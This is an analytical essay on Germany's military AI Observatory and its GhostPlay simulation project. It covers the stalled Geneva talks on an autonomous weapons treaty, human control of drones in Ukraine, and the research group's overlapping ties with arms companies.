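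The Geneva conference ended shortly before five in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. A large majority favoured such a mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push and wanted to negotiate the treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision, and Russia objected. The conference settled for asking states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might contain no legal obligations. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028.

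That leaves national rules and voluntary promises as the main limits specific to autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war still apply. States that want more could negotiate outside the convention, as others did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia, China and the United States joined neither treaty, and they could easily stay out of a ban on autonomous weapons too.

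Hofstetter and Verbovszky mention the international debate in one sentence and wrongly place it at the Conference on Disarmament, a different Geneva body from the one that hosts it. The slip is small but fits their study, in which they treat autonomous weapons as a problem for designers and commanders and show little interest in diplomacy.

### How far good design answers the objections

Value-based engineering suits the responsible-use approach. The ministry wants operators to understand a weapon and judge its reliability, and the method can turn this aim into displays, tests and records. The ministry must also ensure that weapons built by outside companies respect NATO's principles for responsible use, and a documented list of values and requirements would help it check. For high-risk systems, the AI must pass a set of tests without a single failure under the ministry's rules. This partly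 meets the officers' request for standards, but no set of tests can rule out failure in a situation nobody thought to include.

Accountability is harder to settle. Everyone in this debate agrees that a court cannot punish a machine, and Hofstetter and Verbovszky conclude that the commander must answer for what it does. But if a properly trained commander uses an approved system within its limits and it kills a family, a criminal court may have no grounds to convict, because the commander neither intended the deaths nor was careless. The state remains responsible under international law, and an investigation may find fault with the manufacturer or the testers. Critics of autonomous weapons fear that each of these parties will blame another. Good records make such disputes easier to settle, but the law still has to specify who is liable.

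The disagreement over predictability is sharper, because Borchert sees value in machines that do the unexpected. His introduction discusses the Valkyrie, an experimental US drone that gave its infrared sensors a better view by performing a series of rolls its operators had not foreseen. Borchert objects to calling such behaviour potentially harmful merely because nobody expected it, since surprise is a principle of war. He cares more about whether engineers can explain and verify how the system produces this behaviour.

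An explanation after the fact may be enough for a manoeuvre, but it is less convincing for the choice of a target, because it comes too late for the people hit. The ICRC asks for effects that people can predict beforehand. A designer might meet this demand by fixing the targets, area and time of operation in advance, while leaving the flight path to the machine. Borchert does not make this distinction, although the German and French conditions would allow it.

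Better design does least to answer the objection to delegating killing to machines. Hofstetter and Verbovszky take dignity seriously, including the enemy's. But they also count protecting a tank's own crew as part of human dignity, and removing the crew protects it very well. Their method allows this protection to be weighed against the enemy's claim to have a person decide. Stop Killer Robots denies that anyone may weigh that claim against other considerations. A better test or a clearer display will not resolve the disagreement, because it is about whether some acts are wrong whatever their results.

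### Ukraine

In his chapter on Ukraine in *The Very Long Game*, Vitaliy Goncharuk grants that supporters of keeping a human in the loop have noble intentions, but doubts that requiring a person to approve every shot works in battle. Only two to five seconds pass between identifying a target and attacking it, which is hardly enough for a considered judgement. Human approval then risks becoming a "formality" that mainly slows the attack. Remote control also makes drones more expensive, and Russian jamming often cuts the link. After a mission, no one can reliably establish whether a person or a program flew the drone, so neither side can verify that the other follows the rule.

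Goncharuk, a country author, concludes that fully autonomous weapons would give a defender significant advantages and could be more precise than conventional artillery. This is his own opinion, and the Observatory has not adopted it. In his introduction, Borchert concludes more cautiously that war changes what people find acceptable, and he leaves open whether such changes last into peacetime.

The time limit is also a serious problem for the Smart Gepard's button, because an operator with two to five seconds would be in the position Goncharuk describes. The German and French conditions are less affected by it, because people can set the area, duration and types of target before the drone takes off. The difficulty of verification counts against a treaty, but it also weakens voluntary promises, which are no easier to check.

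Practice in Ukraine has been more cautious than the chapter might suggest. The American think tank CSIS found in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that the armed forces want to replace soldiers in direct combat with autonomous systems, but that fully autonomous warfare remained an aspiration and human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* gives a practical reason to keep a human in the loop, which is the risk of shooting one's own troops. Recognition software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one.

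Ukraine has gone furthest with autonomy in weapons that target other machines. Its Octopus interceptor is designed to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each attack, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*. In a mass attack, people could die while waiting for approval. This is a strong argument for autonomy in air defence, and the ICRC's proposals would allow it. The argument is much weaker for letting a drone choose which soldier to kill, where the software has to tell friend from enemy, and a fighter from someone trying to surrender.

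The German ministry's rules are stricter than what Goncharuk proposes, but they might not stay that way in a war. K-9000/102 tells staff to take account of how moral preferences change in crises and conflicts, and to adjust ethical principles where necessary, in line with international law. Supporters of a treaty can cite this provision in their favour, because without a treaty a government under attack could drop its own conditions on autonomous weapons and be bound only by the general laws of war.

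## Who uses the work, and how close the Observatory is to the armed forces

The Observatory's most visible readers are soldiers and the people who advise them. The Australian Army's journal gave *The Very Long Game* a long and friendly review. Hamilton and Hepworth, in *Book Review*, call it the most comprehensive analysis of its type to date and recommend it to policymakers, companies and innovation units that want to understand military AI and adopt it faster.

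Hamilton and Hepworth use the book mainly to compare how armed forces organise themselves. They find that most Western-aligned countries have followed the United States in making one senior official, usually a chief AI officer of some kind, responsible for coordination. China has concentrated for longer on "intelligentisation", which means winning through information dominance. Hamilton and Hepworth suggest that armies may gain more by letting soldiers in the field find uses for AI than by managing it from the centre.

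The reviewers also add to Borchert's doubts about data. An enemy could corrupt the data that trains a system, or feed it false inputs in battle. Synthetic data can fill some gaps, but developers still have to make assumptions about future enemies. The reviewers do not mention GhostPlay, but its AI learns from simulated battles, so it depends on such assumptions too.

They are less careful about Ukraine. They write that the country's experience suggests keeping a human in the loop may be outdated, and they repeat the word "formality" for human oversight. This is Goncharuk's argument, but they do not name him. Readers in another army can thus mistake one country author's opinion for a finding of the whole book.

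Hamilton and Hepworth conclude that as armed forces adopt AI more systematically, states will need new systems of governance and assurance to keep its use responsible and lawful. Many critics of military AI would welcome that conclusion, even though it comes from a sympathetic review in an army journal.

Other evidence of use is weaker. NATO lists the book on a defence education portal, with a one-sentence description of its contents and no assessment. The listing makes the book easier for instructors to find, but does not show that anyone teaches from it. ICDS has Borchert's biography on its conference website, which suggests that the organisers invited him to speak. Personal connections may spread the work further than such listings do. According to the author notes in Borchert and colleagues' German study, in 2023 Borchert was also a fellow at a security studies centre in Bonn and an expert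 for a think tank in The Hague, while Schütz was a fellow of the German Council on Foreign Relations.

In *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI?*, Werner (2026) asks what the Bundeswehr needs for AI to make it significantly readier for war. Werner cites a 2024 work by Borchert and colleagues, probably the book, for the observation that military AI is spreading. But Werner works at GIDS, the Hamburg institute that Schaal co-directs, so the citation is poor evidence of the Observatory's reach.

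Like the Observatory, Werner finds that the Bundeswehr seems to treat AI as a supplement to traditional weapons and concepts. But Werner treats ethics quite differently, giving it a large part of the study. Werner argues that handing a machine the "decision" to kill is new, and that the public will accept a comprehensive AI doctrine only if it has a solid ethical basis. Borchert and colleagues, by contrast, mostly describe public acceptance as a limit on effectiveness.

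Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz*, also want the Bundeswehr to use AI actively, develop it with companies and change its mindset. They wrote the paper for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats. This agreement does not show that the Observatory influenced them, because the war in Ukraine could have led many people in German defence policy to the same view independently. For the same reason, crediting the Observatory with the ministry's change of tone in 2026 would require a document that connects the two.

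### Press coverage

Journalists have shown more interest in GhostPlay than in the Observatory. In 2023 Defense News described GhostPlay as a virtual battlefield on which procurement officials could try out drones and air defences and find their weaknesses at the design stage. The article identifies Borchert by his consultancy and does not mention the Observatory. It takes its technical claims from Hofstetter, Borchert and a paper by the project's staff, which calls its results preliminary. It contains no assessment by an outside expert.

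Aitken (2023) retold much of this for a general American audience in a September Fox News story, *German military plows millions into AI 'environment' for weapons tests*. The story quotes Schaal from a press release as GhostPlay's project manager, again without mentioning the Observatory. It also describes the arms company Hensoldt as financing the project, although it reports that the German ministry paid for it and other accounts list Hensoldt as a partner.

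The trade press also relied on the companies. ASDNews' *Hensoldt Simulates Defence Systems of the Future* (2021) announces the project from Hensoldt's side and gives the project's end date as 2024. This coverage shows that the people who run the Observatory are better known to the press as developers of military software, but it is not evidence that the Observatory's research is good or bad.

Accounts differ on who leads GhostPlay. Mönch's *Three-year ‘GhostPlay’ Project to Examine Automated Decision-Making*, which draws on a Hensoldt statement, names Hensoldt. Defense News reports that 21strategies, Hofstetter's company, leads it together with the other partners. Borchert and colleagues name the Hamburg university. They are probably right formally, since dtec.bw exists to fund the two universities' research. Still, it is unclear from the outside who decides what GhostPlay works on, which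 matters for judging how academic the project is.

### Overlapping roles

Every Observatory study describes the group near the front as "an integral element of GhostPlay". GhostPlay's original consortium consists of the university, Hensoldt, 21strategies and Borchert Consulting & Research, which Borchert runs. Several people therefore hold more than one role.

| Person | Work for the Observatory | Role in GhostPlay | Other roles |
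|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Schaal | Co-director | Project manager | Professor at the university; co-director of GIDS |
| Heiko Borchert | Co-director | Runs a partner firm | Adviser on defence projects and arms exports |
| Yvonne Hofstetter | Co-author of the study on Innere Führung | Value lead; founder of a partner firm | Germany's representative on a NATO review board for data and AI in 2023 |
| Christian Brandlhuber | Co-author of a 2024 study and other papers | Chief technology officer of a partner firm | None listed in these papers |

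Borchert, a director of the Observatory, has the closest ties to the arms industry through his outside work. His ICDS biography, updated in September 2024, describes him as instrumental in several export campaigns by major European defence companies, the kind of company the Observatory studies. It does not name the companies or the buyers. The biography also says he helped set up industrial consortia for PESCO, the EU's framework for joint military projects, and for an EU defence research programme.

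Readers of the German study can learn part of this only by combining two passages. The author note says that Borchert runs a consulting firm but doesn't name it or mention exports. The firm's name appears 25 pages later, in the list of GhostPlay's partners.

Hofstetter's roles also overlap. In their study of Innere Führung, Hofstetter and Verbovszky cite the records of their interviews with ten officers under the name of 21strategies. The company therefore seems to have held the interview records for a university study of military ethics, and it had a commercial interest in military AI that officers would willingly use.

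Borchert and colleagues report that members of NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board sympathised with the ethics standard that GhostPlay was trying out. They do not mention there that Germany's representative on the board was Hofstetter, who was responsible for applying the standard in GhostPlay. Their footnote cites an anonymous interview and refers readers to the study by Hofstetter and Verbovszky, which lists both of Hofstetter's roles in its author note. Other board members may also have liked the standard. But a reader could easily conclude that the approval came from outside the project, and it is impossible to tell how far it did.

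### Drone swarms and a naval successor

GhostPlay also works directly for the armed forces. In Wild Hornets, the project on swarm tactics, the army's concepts office asked the team to test its ideas for small drones that would accompany helicopters and attack air defences. The office supplied the scenarios and asked which properties such drones would need and what AI would add. Borchert and colleagues report more than 1.2 million simulated runs in *Erfolg braucht Taktik*. *Are You REDy?* (2026), a later article on the same study, gives about 1.8 million, presumably because the team ran more simulations.

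Besides its analysis, the team developed an additional reconnaissance tactic at the army office's request, and on 2 May 2024 it demonstrated parts of its work on a real drone swarm at a Bundeswehr research institute. The Observatory describes its task as monitoring and analysing how armed forces use AI, but in Wild Hornets its two directors helped to develop the AI and then reported on it.

The work also gives the consortium a stake in the debate about autonomous weapons, because a treaty with strict rules on human control could restrict software that lets a swarm divide up an attack among its members. The Observatory, which has been silent on a treaty, therefore has something to lose from one.

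The naval successor, GhostPlay@SEA, has more industrial partners. Rozouvan, in *Atlas Elektronik takes lead on GhostPlay@SEA naval simulation project*, reports that the project is led by Atlas Elektronik, a naval electronics company whose parent, thyssenkrupp Marine Systems, builds warships. The other members are Rheinmetall Electronics, a NATO centre that specialises in confined and shallow waters, and the four original partners. The project simulates tactics for unmanned boats and aircraft and is meant to help navies develop new capabilities.

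In the naval project, 21strategies develops the decision-making AI and Hensoldt supplies models of sensors. Borchert's firm analyses conflicts and develops scenarios to assess what armed forces need now and in future, while the university's research helps to keep the scenarios realistic. This is close to the work in the Observatory's studies, which also covers what armed forces will need. A finding that they need more AI could therefore help the companies in the same consortium.

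*Are You REDy?* comes close to advertising. It urges the Bundeswehr to invite allies to test their plans in GhostPlay's simulation, which it says offers all the advantages of a test laboratory at a fraction of the cost of real trials, but it gives no cost figures. It also warns planners not to fall for defence contractors' promises. That is good advice, but defence contractors are partners in GhostPlay, and the main text does not mention them. The article does disclose its funding from dtec.bw.

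The article likens the simulation to the European Central Bank's stress tests of the financial system. But the central bank supervises banks and does not sell the products whose risks it examines. An army that wanted the same assurance would need someone outside the consortium to set the tests and check the results.

### Critics of military research

Critics have mostly attacked larger targets than the Observatory. In *The New Spirit* (2025), Marischka, who writes for the German anti-militarist group IMI, describes how the Bundeswehr has opened up to start-ups and venture capital. Marischka argues that entrepreneurs build production lines first and then pressure politicians to buy. Marischka also recalls a scandal over consultants in the defence ministry, in which a small circle of people moved between consulting firms and official posts. That complaint could easily be adapted to the overlapping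 roles in Hamburg, but Marischka names neither the Observatory nor GhostPlay.

In *Krieg, KI und Kontrollverlust* (2025), Marischka discusses a Bundeswehr trial in which small drones positioned themselves to survey a battlefield. In their German study, Borchert and colleagues use what appears to be the same trial to illustrate how AI can speed up cooperation between drones and ground forces. Marischka sees a loss of control, arguing that manufacturers could make attack drones more autonomous with a software update while the drones sit in a depot, and that outsiders might never learn when the weapons crossed a threshold.

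Campaigners also object to military work at universities in general. *How the hype around AI helps to legitimise the militarisation*, by the Dutch anti-arms-trade group Stop Wapenhandel, makes this case for Europe as a whole. In Germany, campaigners usually demand a civil clause. A working paper from the trade union ver.di quotes a 2022 statement by the heads of the academy acatech that only Bremen and Thuringia had put such clauses into their university laws. These campaigns have paid Hamburg little attention, perhaps because a university that exists to educate officers is unlikely to adopt one.

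The Federal Audit Office has also criticised the Bundeswehr, in a special report published by the Bundestag that calls the forces top-heavy and warns against wasting additional money. These criticisms are about organisation and staffing, so they do not directly concern the Observatory.

The Wissenschaftsrat made the most relevant criticism when it evaluated dtec.bw in 2023. It found that most of the centre's 68 projects had so far produced too little scientific work, relative to their money and staff, to pass a competitive academic review, even allowing for the time needed to hire people and buy equipment. It also objected to the two universities splitting the money equally and wanted it allocated by scientific criteria. If the programme continued, it said, independent experts should judge the quality of projects separately from the people who choose them on strategic grounds.

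The council did call some projects innovative and internationally visible, and it said that others added little to science but gave the Bundeswehr technology it badly wanted. In a press release, dtec.bw (2023) presented the evaluation as recognition and support. That is accurate for the council's view of the centre's aims, but it omits the verdict on output. The verdict covers the whole programme, so it does not show whether GhostPlay was one of the stronger or weaker projects.

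### What the ties mean for independence

No known published critic has challenged the Observatory's independence by name. The argument below is therefore an inference from the Observatory's own disclosures and its partners' statements.

GhostPlay is a weak reason to distrust chapters by outside authors, such as those on Canada and Denmark, but a much stronger reason for caution about the papers on Wild Hornets. The same people wrote those papers, built the simulator, developed the tactics and judged the results. They concluded that clever tactics matter more than large numbers of drones. That may be correct, but it would also help a company selling AI tactics. The papers can therefore explain how such tactics work, but they are weaker evidence that anyone should buy them.

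The German study's facts about laws and budgets can be checked, but its preference for third-wave AI and simulation matches what the partners develop. Its defenders can fairly point to its criticism of the ministry that ultimately funds the group, which its authors would hardly have published if they simply took orders.

This is better evidence of independence from the ministry than from industry. The ministry also buys from several GhostPlay partners, and suppliers have their own reasons to complain that a customer buys too little AI, too slowly. A finding that hurt a partner would be stronger evidence of independence from industry, for example that third-wave AI had failed a test or that a cheaper, simpler system had done as well.

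Borchert's criticism of the faith in data is harder to judge. He disagrees with most of the governments in his book, and his reasons do not depend on who pays him. Hamilton and Hepworth, who have no evident stake in GhostPlay, share part of the worry. Yet the same argument favours software that generates its own experience in simulation, and Hofstetter told Defense News that third-wave algorithms set GhostPlay apart. A commercial interest does not make an argument wrong, but it does mean that the case for third-wave AI needs support from people who do not develop it.

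So far the team has offered only partial checks. Professional pilots from Orqa, a Croatian drone maker, flew in the simulation to help validate its models of small drones, and the 2024 demonstration showed that parts of the software could control real aircraft. Neither independently tested whether the tactics would work against a real enemy. Another team could provide a better check by running the army's scenarios on a different simulator or comparing GhostPlay's predictions with field trials. Secrecy would limit what anyone could publish, but the ministry could commission such a comparison and release the overall result.

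Closeness to the armed forces also has benefits. The Wissenschaftsrat counted the universities' direct access to the Bundeswehr and their secure sites among their advantages for sensitive research. Outside critics have much less information. Marischka reports that when a member of parliament asked which attack drones the Bundeswehr was buying and how many, the government classified the answer.

The drawback of the Observatory's closeness to the armed forces is that readers have to take more on trust. Borchert and colleagues explain that they kept their project descriptions general to respect classification. Researchers who rely on officers' goodwill may also be slower to publish something that would embarrass those officers, although there is no published evidence that this has happened.

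The Observatory could reduce the problem with little effort by printing a short statement of interests next to the author notes, naming Borchert's firm, the other partners and any clients affected by the study. This may become more necessary when dtec.bw's European money runs out at the end of 2026. Some arms companies already lead or take part in the Observatory's naval branch, and if such companies paid for the next phase of the work, the group would lose a public funder with no products to sell.
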